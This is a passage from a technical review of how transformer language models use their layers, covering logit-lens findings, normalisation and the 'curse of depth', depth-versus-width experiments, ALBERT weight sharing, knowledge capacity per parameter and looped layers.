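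The number of layers needed varied with the word. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, when the final prediction was a word such as "the", it first ranked first around layer 5, compared with about layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. This measure favours common words because they are the default prediction, but the order was the same when the researchers recorded the last time a word rose to first place instead of the first time.

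Words differed in a similar way when the model recalled facts. When Pythia correctly answered a question with three tokens, as in "New York City", the first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. The later tokens are much easier to predict once the first is in the text.

Multiple-choice questions provide the clearest evidence that the upper half of the layers isn't wasted. By about the middle layer, the lens ranked the valid options, such as A, B, C and D, above all other tokens, but their order kept changing in later layers.

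Gupta and colleagues checked this two-stage pattern without the lens. They took the vector at the answer position from a question about sentiment and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered an exam question. The model still answered with a letter after insertions in the lower layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" after insertions in the upper layers. The model therefore determines the kind of answer at an intermediate depth, and the upper layers select among the options.

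This is compatible with the skipping experiments on Llama, because a layer can help choose the current answer without computing anything that the model will use for later words.

### Longer chains of family relations

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* that earlier tests were too coarse to detect a difference between easy and hard problems. Hu and colleagues had averaged their measures over many tokens, and maths contest problems differ from commonsense quiz questions in more than difficulty.

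Curth and colleagues used family stories instead. Given that John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, the model has to complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". Each further sentence adds one relation to the chain. The chains have two to ten relations, and the stories contain no irrelevant details. The answer is always a single token, so the model cannot write out intermediate steps.

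The researchers used the logit lens to find the layer where the right answer became readable. They tracked when information moved between words with a variant of causal tracing that changes one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", instead of adding noise. If restoring the changed word's original vector at a given layer brings back the original answer, the information is still at that word. If restoring the final word's original vector brings it back, the information has already reached the final word. The model passes the relation on and combines it with others in the layers between these two stages.

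In most of the smaller pretrained models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for every chain length. In several of the larger ones, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, it rose several layers earlier for short chains. Information generally began to leave the changed word at an earlier layer in longer stories, leaving more layers for combining relations.

Curth and colleagues call this evidence limited. They restored vectors in at most 30 stories per setting. They chose only stories where the model's answer changed, whether or not either answer was correct. In stories with more varied relations, information still left the changed word earlier but no longer reached the final word earlier.

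The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. In one version they adjusted only the attention weights, using a lightweight method called LoRA, and in the other they adjusted all the weights.

| | Attention weights only | All weights |
|---|---|---|
| Where the answer becomes readable | at similar layers for all chain lengths | at higher layers for longer chains |
| Layers used to combine relations | more for longer chains | more for longer chains, and more overall |
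| Chains longer than those in training | solved without loss | accuracy falls |
| General language ability | kept | lost |

Both versions learned the task, but the fully fine-tuned models adapted their depth much more. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model still has to reserve some layers for predicting ordinary text if it must keep doing so, such as the lowest ones, which recognise words. The fully fine-tuned models can use those layers for the family relations. They may fail on longer chains because they already use every layer on the chains in training.

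This and the small models trained on arithmetic suggest that the transformer design doesn't force a model to use the same depth for every problem. Pretraining on general text seems to be a large part of why most models do.

### The curse of depth

In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) define the curse as deeper layers contributing much less than earlier ones, "but not nothing". They attribute it to where a model normalises its vectors.

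BERT normalises its running vector after each addition, an arrangement known as Post-LN. Most current models use Pre-LN, which normalises only the copy of the vector that enters an attention step or feed-forward network. With $F$ for either kind of step:

$$\text{Post-LN: } x' = \mathrm{LN}\big(x + F(x)\big) \qquad\qquad \text{Pre-LN: } x' = x + F\big(\mathrm{LN}(x)\big)$$

In a Pre-LN model, nothing shrinks the running vector between layers, so it grows as the layers add to it. Each layer still receives an input of standard size and adds an output of roughly constant size. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) shows mathematically that layers near the output can therefore change the result much less than earlier layers can.

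For example, if each addition has length 1 and is at right angles to the vector so far, the vector has length $\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ additions. The next addition is $1/\sqrt{n}$ as long as the vector it joins. That ratio is 1/2 after four additions and 1/8 after 64. Sun and colleagues calculate that the vector's variance (its squared length, in this example) grows at least in proportion to depth and at most exponentially. If it grows exponentially, the highest layers pass on their input almost unchanged.

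Post-LN has the opposite problem. Suppose that at each step the vector and the addition to it both have length 1 and are at right angles. Their sum has length $\sqrt{2}$, so normalising it back to 1 divides everything in it by $\sqrt{2}$. Every addition makes an equally large change when it is added, but after 12 more steps only 1/64 of its length remains, unless a later layer renews it. The signal that adjusts the weights during training also shrinks as it passes down through the layers, so the lower layers learn poorly.

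Li and colleagues tested the explanation by removing single layers. In Llama 2 7B, a Pre-LN model, removing one layer between about 20 and 30 barely affected the MMLU score, while removing an early layer reduced it substantially. On SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a passage, removing a late layer from BERT-large did more harm than removing an early one, and removing layer 2 or layer 3 slightly improved the score.

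BERT and Llama differ in many other ways, so the researchers also trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in normalisation, and found the same contrast. The result for current models therefore doesn't apply to BERT, where the lower layers seem to be weaker.

This seems to contradict Sajjad and colleagues, who did the most damage by removing BERT-base's bottom layers. But they removed several neighbouring layers at once and fine-tuned the model afterwards, whereas Li and colleagues measured the effect of a missing layer directly. BERT needs fine-tuning before it can do SQuAD, and fine-tuning tends to change the upper layers most. Removing one of those layers afterwards takes away part of what BERT learned for the task. If a layer is removed before fine-tuning, the remaining layers can learn to compensate. When Sajjad and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, removed the top six layers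 and fine-tuned it again, it scored nearly as well as when they removed the layers first.

### Better use of depth is not always a better model

In experiments by Li and colleagues, Post-LN did not outperform Pre-LN despite its strong upper layers. With 130 million parameters, the two had almost the same perplexity, 26.95 for Post-LN and 26.78 for Pre-LN (lower is better). With 250 million, only Pre-LN trained successfully. A model with Post-LN in the first quarter of its layers and Pre-LN in the rest did better than either.

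Layers that each contribute little can also improve a model together. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which layers were less effective and more redundant in deeper Pre-LN models. But in *LayerRoPE* (2026), the loss of Pre-LN models kept improving up to 256 layers and got worse at 512, while Post-LN models failed at 192 layers and above.

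Sun and colleagues' remedy is to multiply the normalised input of layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$ so that the running vector grows more slowly. They report better results for models with 130 million to 7 billion parameters. But Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, trained models of two sizes with this remedy and found that these models used their upper layers less than ordinary models did.

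Kapl and colleagues had more success with models that start with a few layers and grow during training, as the training procedure repeatedly copies layers into the middle of the stack. On a variable-tracking task, an ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters came close to its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models' accuracy kept rising up to the last layer.

The best grown model solved 18.6% of maths word problems, compared with 13.8% for the ordinary one. After further training on mathematical text, the gap narrowed to 24.6% against 23.3%. The two models had the same loss on ordinary text and similar scores, 19.1 and 18.6, on factual questions without a source text. Using more of the depth seems to help the model carry out steps of computation but to make little difference to how many facts it can supply.

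### Masked models of proteins

BERT differs from Llama in its training task as well as its normalisation. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check on whether the training task matters. It covers 26 protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of text. Some predict the next amino acid, while others, such as the ESM2 family, fill in masked ones, as BERT does with words.

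Every position in a masked model can attend to every other, so there are no "later words" to measure. The researchers therefore masked 15% of the positions, skipped a layer at only some positions, and measured the effect at the masked positions where they had not skipped the layer.

Skipping many of ESM2's late layers had only minor effects, and this pattern was stronger in larger models. The larger models could also predict the effects of mutations well from their middle layers, and later layers improved these predictions little. Late layers can therefore contribute little even in a model trained with masking.

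However, the masked models had a second region of weak effects near the bottom, which the next-token models lacked. In the ESM3 family, which handles protein structures as well as sequences, the weakest effects were mainly in the early layers. Siji and colleagues suggest that the first 60% of ESM3's layers mostly convert the two kinds of input into a common form.

The study varied the training task but not the placement of normalisation, so it can't show whether Post-LN would have kept the upper layers of these models active. Protein models also choose among only about 20 amino acids, which may need less refinement than choosing among tens of thousands of word pieces.

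### Redundant on average, needed on some inputs

An average score can hide what a layer does for particular inputs. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and removing a layer makes six right answers wrong and five wrong answers right. Accuracy falls by only one point, although 11 answers have changed. Counting the changed answers would give a much better idea of what the layer does.

A layer may also matter for only one kind of problem. Removing the top half of BERT-base lowers its score by 0.7 points on recognising duplicate questions and by 3.5 on matching questions with answers. Removing half the layers of a larger model did little harm to its exam score but much more to its performance in mathematics. Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest effect they saw, but they tested only ten problems, too few to reveal a layer that matters in one problem out of a hundred.

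A layer that changes the vector only slightly may still be important. Sajjad and colleagues removed the BERT layers whose output for the start symbol was most similar to their input (layers 3, 5, 8 and 9), and the shortened model did poorly.

Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Write Back the Δ* that neighbouring layers in Gemma 3 1B have very similar vectors, but the small differences add up over longer spans of layers. They tested whether the accumulated change was useful by subtracting a lower layer's vector from an upper layer's and feeding the difference back into the lower layer. They froze the model's own weights and trained a small added network to choose which differences to feed back and where.

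Accuracy on reasoning tests rose by 2.1 to 2.3 points on average, and by 4.7 points on questions that require several steps. In a simpler version with a fixed connection, feeding back the difference lowered Gemma's perplexity from 30.8 to 29.2. Feeding back the lower layer's own vector raised it slightly, to 31.1, so the extra processing alone can't explain the benefit. The upper layers had computed something the lower layers could use, but in an ordinary pass the lower layers have finished before it is available.

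## Training deeper and shallower models

Removing layers from a trained model shows which layers that model can do without, but not how well a shallower model would perform if it had been trained at that depth from the start. To find that out, researchers have to train models of several depths and compare them. Adding layers normally changes the model's size or width too, because a deeper model has more parameters unless its layers are made narrower. Some researchers avoid this trade-off by using the same weights in several layers.

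### Twelve and 24 layers at one width

BERT-base and BERT-large differ in width as well as depth, but Devlin and colleagues also trained a model with BERT-base's 12 layers and BERT-large's width. They fine-tuned each model five times per task and averaged the accuracy.

| Layers | Width | Perplexity on masked words | Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | Positive or negative? (SST-2) |
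|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 768 | 5.84 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 88.4 |
| 6 | 768 | 4.68 | 81.9 | 84.8 | 91.3 |
| 12 | 768 | 3.99 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 92.9 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 3.54 | 85.7 | 86.9 | 93.3 |
| 24 | 1,024 | 3.23 | 86.6 | 87.8 | 93.7 |

Widening the 12-layer model added 1.3 points on MNLI, 0.2 on MRPC and 0.4 on SST-2. Then doubling its depth added another 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4. Depth therefore accounts for somewhat less than half of BERT-large's lead over the original 12-layer model on MNLI, half on SST-2 and most of it on MRPC. The MRPC figure is the least reliable, because a gain of 0.9 points on 408 evaluation pairs amounts to fewer than four additional correct answers.

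Widening the model added about 74 million parameters and deepening it added about 151 million, so widening improved MNLI accuracy roughly three times as much per parameter. The comparison slightly favours width, because the extra layers were added second, to a model that was already better. A 24-layer model of width 768 would have allowed a fairer comparison, but the published results don't include one.

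The gains also shrink with each doubling of depth. On MNLI they are 4.0 points from 3 to 6 layers, 2.5 from 6 to 12, and 0.9 from 12 to 24, where both models are wider.

### Twenty-four small BERTs

Turc, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Well-Read Students Learn Better*, trained 24 BERTs with 2 to 12 layers and widths from 128 to 768. They concluded that depth matters more than width. For example, a six-layer model of width 512 (35.4 million parameters) clearly beat a larger two-layer model of width 768 (39.2 million) on SST-2.

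Those totals include the input word vectors, which take up more than half of the wider model. With about $12d^2$ parameters per layer of width $d$, the layers themselves contain

$$6 \cdot 12 \cdot 512^2 \approx 18.9 \text{ million}, \qquad 2 \cdot 12 \cdot 768^2 \approx 14.2 \text{ million}$$

so the deeper model had more parameters where the processing happens. Two layers is also an extreme case, and the result says little about going from 12 to 24.

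Extra depth helped only the models that were first pretrained on general text. When Turc and colleagues trained the same designs on the labelled task alone, accuracy mostly tracked the number of parameters. Models seem to need pretraining to learn whatever the extra layers contribute.

The same study compared small models trained at their own depth with models cut from the bottom of a 12-layer BERT. The cut models did worse, and the shallowest lost more than 73% of the benefit of pretraining. This fits the stretching effect. In a 12-layer model, ten more layers process the output of the bottom two, while a two-layer model has to turn words into a prediction in just two layers, so its layers learn to do different things.

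*When More Becomes Less* (2026), a study of how language models respond to repetition, reused three of these BERTs and found an effect that was absent with two layers and strong with four. The four-layer model was also twice as wide, but doubling the width again at four layers changed almost nothing. This suggests that some behaviour depends on a minimum depth, although the effect isn't a semantic ability.

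### How much depth a given width can use

If a model's total size is fixed, adding layers means making them narrower. Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020), in *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention*, worked out when the extra depth is worth the lost width. Their proof covers a simplified network. Its layers combine words through queries, keys and values, but have no normalisation, softmax (the step that turns attention scores into weights) or other non-linear function.

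They measure how well such a network can relate one half of the input words to the other half. Any function of the two halves can be written as a sum of products in which one factor depends only on the first half and the other only on the second. The separation rank is the smallest number of products that will do. With one number $x$ from the first half and one number $y$ from the second,

$$(x+y)^2 = x^2 \cdot 1 \;+\; 2x \cdot y \;+\; 1 \cdot y^2$$

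has separation rank 3, while $x \cdot y$ has rank 1. A function of rank 1 handles each half on its own and cannot check whether the two are consistent.

A rough count explains why depth pays at first and then loses its advantage. Each layer multiplies a query, a key and a value, all of which come from the layer below. The output is therefore a polynomial whose degree triples with every layer and reaches about $D = 3^L$ after $L$ layers. But a vector of width $d$ has only $d$ numbers to build terms from. The number of different terms of degree $D$ is limited to roughly $d^D$ while $D$ is smaller than $d$, and to roughly $D^d$ once it is larger. Taking logarithms gives the two regimes:

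$$L < \log_3 d:\;\; \log_3(\text{rank}) \sim 3^L \log_3 d \qquad\qquad L > \log_3 d:\;\; \log_3(\text{rank}) \sim d \cdot L$$

Below the threshold, adding a layer triples the logarithm of the rank, and a shallower network would have to be impractically wide to match a deeper one. Above the threshold, doubling the depth works about as well as doubling the width.

Levine and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of this form. For the lower bounds, they evaluate the network on a grid of inputs and put the outputs in a matrix, with rows for the first half of the words and columns for the second. The rank of this matrix cannot exceed the separation rank. The entries are polynomials in the weights, so if one setting of the weights gives the matrix a high rank, almost every setting does.

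Taken literally, the threshold is about six layers for both BERTs ($\log_3 768 \approx 6.0$ and $\log_3 1024 \approx 6.3$), which would put both far beyond it. Ordinary transformers behave differently. The researchers trained next-word models with 6 to 48 layers and looked for the width at which a deeper network of the same size starts to win. Their fit is

$$\ln d = 5.039 + 0.0555\,L$$

The theory predicts the straight line, which the measurements follow closely ($R^2 = 0.998$), but not its slope. In the simplified network, the width has to triple for each extra layer, but in the fit it grows by only 6%, doubling about every 12.5 layers. The practical advice therefore depends more on the experiments than on the proof.

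According to the fit, a 12-layer network would do better with more layers once its width passes about 300. BERT-base has 12 layers and a width of 768. The fitted optimum is 23 layers of width 555 for a network of BERT-base's size and 32 layers of width 886 for one of BERT-large's size, so both models appear too shallow, BERT-base more so. But the fit describes prediction loss in next-word models with a vocabulary of only 2,000 word pieces. The best shape could be different for a masked encoder like BERT or for a semantic task.

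The experiments also turned up something the theory had not predicted. In small networks, the deeper of two equally large models was actually worse.

### Newer evidence on being too deep

The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two models with 1.01 billion parameters each, not counting word vectors. The 36-layer model was consistently better than the wider nine-layer one. This supports the part of Levine and colleagues' fit that favours depth. Their fit puts the optimum for that size at around 40 layers.

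For larger models the evidence conflicts. Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, trained 30 designs with up to 7 billion parameters and found that adding layers increases the loss beyond a depth that depends on width. Their 64-layer model had a loss 0.12 nats higher than their 32-layer model (nats are the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). They agree with Levine and colleagues that a network can be too deep for its width, but disagree on where that happens, since Levine's earlier fit recommends 54 layers at this size. The 64-layer model had 7% fewer parameters, which probably explains only a small part of the gap.

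Encoders can also stop benefiting from added depth. In *From 2.1M Hours of Raw Broadcast Audio to Finnish Speech SSL* (2026), transformer speech encoders of equal size improved with depth up to 18 layers, but 24 layers did no better than 18 on five of six test sets. However, speech recognition is a very indirect measure of semantic knowledge.

*Step by Step Network* (Han, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why very deep networks stop improving. First, for a fixed amount of computation, width has to shrink with the square root of depth. Second, early in training, the additions from many untrained layers outweigh the input. In an image model with 482 layers, the input's share of the running vector fell almost to zero, compared with about half in a 122-layer model. Neither BERT model is nearly that deep, so the reduced width is the more relevant reason here.

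### New combinations of familiar parts

A model can have a lower prediction loss without handling meaning better. *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues, 2023) directly tested a semantic ability called compositional generalisation, which is the ability to interpret new combinations of familiar parts. In COGS, one of the paper's datasets, a model learns to translate sentences into formulas that state who did what to whom. The training examples might contain "hedgehog" only as a subject, while the test uses it as an object.

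The researchers built three families of next-word models, with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters. Within a family every model had the same size. They made room for extra layers by narrowing the feed-forward networks and left the width of the vectors alone. With $d$ for the vector width and $f$ for the feed-forward width, a layer has

$$4d^2 + 2df$$

parameters, so a model with twice as many layers has to make do with half this amount in each.

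| | 41 million | 134 million | 374 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth with the lowest perplexity | 5 layers | 12 layers | 24 layers |
| Perplexity of the one-layer model, relative to the best | 1.59 | 1.86 | 1.99 |
| Depth where COGS accuracy levels off | 4–6 layers | 4–6 layers | 4–6 layers |

Most of the improvement in perplexity came from the first few layers, with a large gain from one to two layers and a much smaller one from two to four. Performance began to fall once the feed-forward network became narrower than the vectors it received. Larger models could benefit from more layers when predicting words, as in the fit by Levine and colleagues, but the depth at which compositional accuracy levelled off did not change with model size. On GeoQuery, where the task is to write database queries about US geography, that depth was two to four layers in every family.

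Petty and colleagues tested whether deeper models generalise better only because they are better language models overall. They fine-tuned the deeper models from earlier points in training, when they predicted words no better than a fully trained shallow model. The deeper models still generalised better, up to about six layers. Each condition was run only once.

The plateau at four to six layers does not show how many layers it takes to compose meanings. Part of that depth goes into writing the formula, since scores level off at two to four layers on a variant of COGS that expresses the same sentences in a simpler notation. More importantly, depth helped almost exclusively with familiar words in new positions. When the sentence structure was new, for example with clauses nested more deeply than in training, even the deepest of the largest models failed systematically. Scores level off because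 a few layers are enough for words in new positions and none of the depths tested was enough for new structures.

The design also doesn't separate the effect of depth from the effect of more attention. Each added layer includes a full attention step, while the feed-forward networks shrink to keep the model's total size constant. A six-layer model therefore has six times as many attention parameters as a one-layer model of the same size.

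### One set of weights for every layer

A new layer normally adds both a step of computation and a set of weights that can store information. ALBERT separates the two by using the same weights in every layer. In *ALBERT*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how much this sharing lowers the scores of a 12-layer model as wide as BERT-base. The table gives F1 for the two versions of SQuAD and accuracy for the other tasks.

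| Task | All weights separate (108 million) | Attention shared (83 million) | Feed-forward shared (57 million) | Everything shared (31 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding answers in a passage (SQuAD 1.1) | 90.4 | 89.9 | 89.2 | 88.6 |
| The same, with unanswerable questions (SQuAD 2.0) | 80.4 | 80.0 | 78.2 | 79.2 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 84.5 | 84.0 | 81.5 | 82.0 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 92.8 | 91.4 | 90.8 | 90.6 |
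| School exams in reading comprehension (RACE) | 68.2 | 67.7 | 62.6 | 63.3 |

Sharing all the weights across layers removed more than two thirds of the parameters and lowered the average score by 2.5 points. The RACE score fell the most, by 4.9 points, but RACE also had the most errors to begin with. Errors rose by 15% on RACE, 16% on MNLI and 31% on SST-2, so these results don't show that reading comprehension needs separate weights more than other tasks do.

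Sharing the feed-forward networks caused most of the drop in performance. This would be expected if these networks store most of the knowledge, as the editing studies assume. But they also have twice as many parameters as the attention steps, so sharing them removes more, and none of the five tasks requires facts that aren't in the text.

ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so no single layer can be the one that stores hypernymy. Probes can still read the relation from ALBERT nearly as well as from BERT, and they do better on some of ALBERT's layers than on others. These differences between layers can only reflect how far the computation has progressed.

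Lan and colleagues also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters at 18 million. Few experiments separate the effect of more computation steps so cleanly from the effect of more parameters.

| Layers | SQuAD 1.1 | MNLI | SST-2 | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.1 | 66.4 | 80.8 | 40.1 |
| 3 | 79.8 | 77.7 | 86.7 | 54.0 |
| 6 | 86.4 | 81.2 | 88.9 | 60.9 |
| 12 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 91.7 | 66.7 |
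| 24 | 90.3 | 83.3 | 91.5 | 68.7 |
| 48 | 90.0 | 83.4 | 91.9 | 66.9 |

One layer is nearly enough to guess sentiment decently, presumably because single words like "awful" are such strong clues. A one-layer model can barely find an answer in a passage, but a six-layer model does it well. Beyond 12 layers, only the RACE score clearly improves, and it falls back at 48. A much wider ALBERT has the same average score, 88.7, with 12 layers as with 24.

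The deeper models in the table started from the weights of the shallower ones, so they also trained for longer. The extra training probably matters little at 24 layers, because a 24-layer model trained from scratch scored about the same.

BERT and ALBERT allow a loose comparison. Going from 12 to 24 layers at width 1,024 raised BERT's MNLI score by 0.9 points but did not improve ALBERT's. The extra layers gave BERT new weights, whereas ALBERT reuses the same weights in every layer. BERT-large's gain on this task may therefore have come mostly from having room to store more information. Alternatively, sharing one set of weights may keep ALBERT from making good use of many layers.

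### Two bits per parameter

If extra layers add storage only because they contain parameters, a deep and a shallow model of the same size should store the same number of facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this with invented people. Each had a random name, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and a program turned these into short English biographies. Because the facts were random, the researchers knew exactly how much information there was to learn, about 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name.

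They then calculated how much of it a model had stored. With $N$ people, $N_0$ possible names, $S_0$ possible sets of attributes and $P$ parameters, the capacity ratio is

$$R = \frac{N \log_2 \dfrac{N_0}{e^{p_1}} + N \log_2 \dfrac{S_0}{e^{p_2}}}{P}$$

where $p_1$ is the model's loss on the names and $p_2$ its loss on the attributes. A model that knows every attribute has $p_2 = 0$ and gets credit for all 47.6 bits. One that only guesses at random has $p_2 = \ln S_0$ and gets no credit for them.

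When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, GPT-2 models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Depth and width made no difference, except that one-layer models stored slightly less. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters could hold just under 4 million of these biographies. When each fact appeared only 100 times, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

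*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reviews a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter for similar models, so the exact figure is unsettled. The relevant finding is that capacity depends on a model's size and hardly at all on its shape.

Models without feed-forward networks stored as much per parameter as models with them when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, they stored less by a factor of more than 1.5. Attention weights can evidently hold facts too, though they learn them more slowly, so a search limited to feed-forward neurons could miss some facts.

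The measurements also imply a limit on how concentrated knowledge can be. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the weights to 8 bits each with almost no loss of capacity. A model that stores an average of 2 bits per parameter in 8-bit weights needs at least a quarter of those weights for its facts, which is more than one or two layers of a 12-layer model contain. A single fact could still be stored in a few neurons, and the limit applies only to a model that has reached its capacity, which a model trained on ordinary text may not have done.

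### The same layers, several times over

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, ran a short stack of layers several times in a row, which they call looping. Four layers looped six times perform 24 steps of computation using only four layers' weights.

On artificial problems, accuracy depended almost entirely on the number of passes through a layer, whether the model repeated one layer or used separate ones. A one-layer model could not add 32 three-digit numbers at all, but one layer looped 12 times got 99.6% right, and 12 separate layers got 100%. On symbolic maths problems, one layer scored 24.5% in a single pass and 73.2% in eight, the same as eight separate layers.

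The researchers then trained language models, the largest with 24 layers and a billion parameters, on 250 billion word pieces of ordinary text. They tested the models on questions without a source text, questions about a given passage, maths word problems, and "reasoning primitives", such as finding $d$ after reading $a=1$, $b=2$, $c=a$, $d=b$.

| Model | Layers' worth of weights | Steps | Facts from memory | Questions about a passage | Maths problems | Reasoning primitives |
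|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, one pass | 4 | 4 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 layers, six passes | 4 | 24 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
| 12 layers, one pass | 12 | 12 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, two passes | 12 | 24 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 12 layers, middle four looped | 12 | 24 | 11.0 | 32.3 | 28.3 | 56.5 |
| 24 layers, one pass | 24 | 24 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |

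Saunshi and colleagues report how much of the gap between the short model and the 24-layer model looping closes:

$$\frac{\text{looped} - \text{one pass}}{\text{24 layers} - \text{one pass}}$$

For the four-layer model, this is 52% for facts from memory, 61% for questions about a passage, 77% for maths problems and 133% for reasoning primitives. On the reasoning primitives, the looped model beat the 24-layer one. They conclude that reasoning needs depth more than parameters, and that memorisation depends more on parameters.

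The contrast is convincing at the extremes, but between remembering facts and reading a passage it is only nine percentage points in this model. Looping also recovered half of the loss in remembered facts without adding any weights, which storage alone can't explain. The model in the fifth row of the table is even harder to reconcile with the conclusion. It runs its first and last four layers once and its middle four layers four times. It has half the weights of the 24-layer model but did almost as well on remembered facts.

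The likely explanation is that a closed-book quiz tests more than storage. The model has to go through several steps to interpret the question, retrieve the fact and produce it in the right form. These models also scored at most 11%, so they may have stored far less than they could. The invented biographies are a better measure of how much a model can store, though the quiz is closer to what people mean by knowing something.

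In another experiment, the researchers kept 24 separate layers but trained them so that each block of four was nearly a copy of the block before. The similarity between the blocks' weights was about 0.98, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The best version scored 12.5 on facts and 57.2 on reasoning primitives, both higher than the ordinary model, with nearly the same perplexity. At a similarity of 0.98, the weights can still differ by about a fifth of their size, and those differences could hold a lot of facts. But the layers evidently can work well without having very different weights.

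Newer studies have found similar results for prediction loss. In *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), looping four layers three times closed 40% of the gap to a model with 12 separate layers in English and 42% in Greek, averaged over three training runs. Saunshi and colleagues' looped language models had closed 34% to 48% of the gap in perplexity.

*Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) warns that stopping a model early can overstate the gains from depth, because the model was not trained on the shortened computation. A model trained with four iterations made steadily better predictions as it ran more of them, but most of that improvement did not come from depth. When the number of block applications was held at eight, the number of distinct iterations made almost no difference. Saunshi and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate model for each number of loops.

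Storage and computation also vary separately between architectures. A later instalment of *Physics of Language Models* (2025) compared transformers with linear models, which replace standard attention with a cheaper mechanism. The linear models stored about 40% more knowledge, while the transformers could reason through two to four times as many steps. In the same study, models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion word pieces, all failed to combine two facts, even in short texts. According to the paper, many comparisons between architectures at that scale are too noisy to trust, and that applies to several of the depth comparisons above.

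### How much of this is about meaning?

Only some of these tests measure semantic ability. Inference, paraphrase and reading comprehension tests measure it because the answer depends on how the parts of a text relate to each other. COGS and GeoQuery come closest to testing the sentence-level relations that researchers probe for in BERT, because the model has to state who did what to whom or what a question refers to. Sentiment also depends on meaning, but a model can often infer it from one word.

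The invented biographies measure the storage of unusually bare facts. A model can learn that one name goes with one university without knowing what a university is. Lexical relations such as "a beagle is a dog" overlap and support one another, unlike random facts, so it is an open question whether they follow the same bits-per-parameter rule.

Addition, variable assignment and the other artificial problems do not involve word meanings. They are substitutes for combining stored facts, which BERT fails to do when it does not infer that houses are bigger than people. Combining facts plausibly needs depth, as variable assignment does, but none of these experiments tests this. Perplexity is an even less direct substitute, because it depends on grammar, facts, style and common phrases together.

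The studies by Devlin, Turc, Petty and their colleagues compare what the finished models can do but don't probe their layers. They therefore don't show whether a deeper model of the same width would spread its knowledge of cause and effect, for example, over more layers. Researchers could test this on the BERTs that Turc and colleagues trained. All 24 have been released, with six depths at each of four widths, and the cumulative probes that Tenney and colleagues ran on BERT-large would work on all of them.
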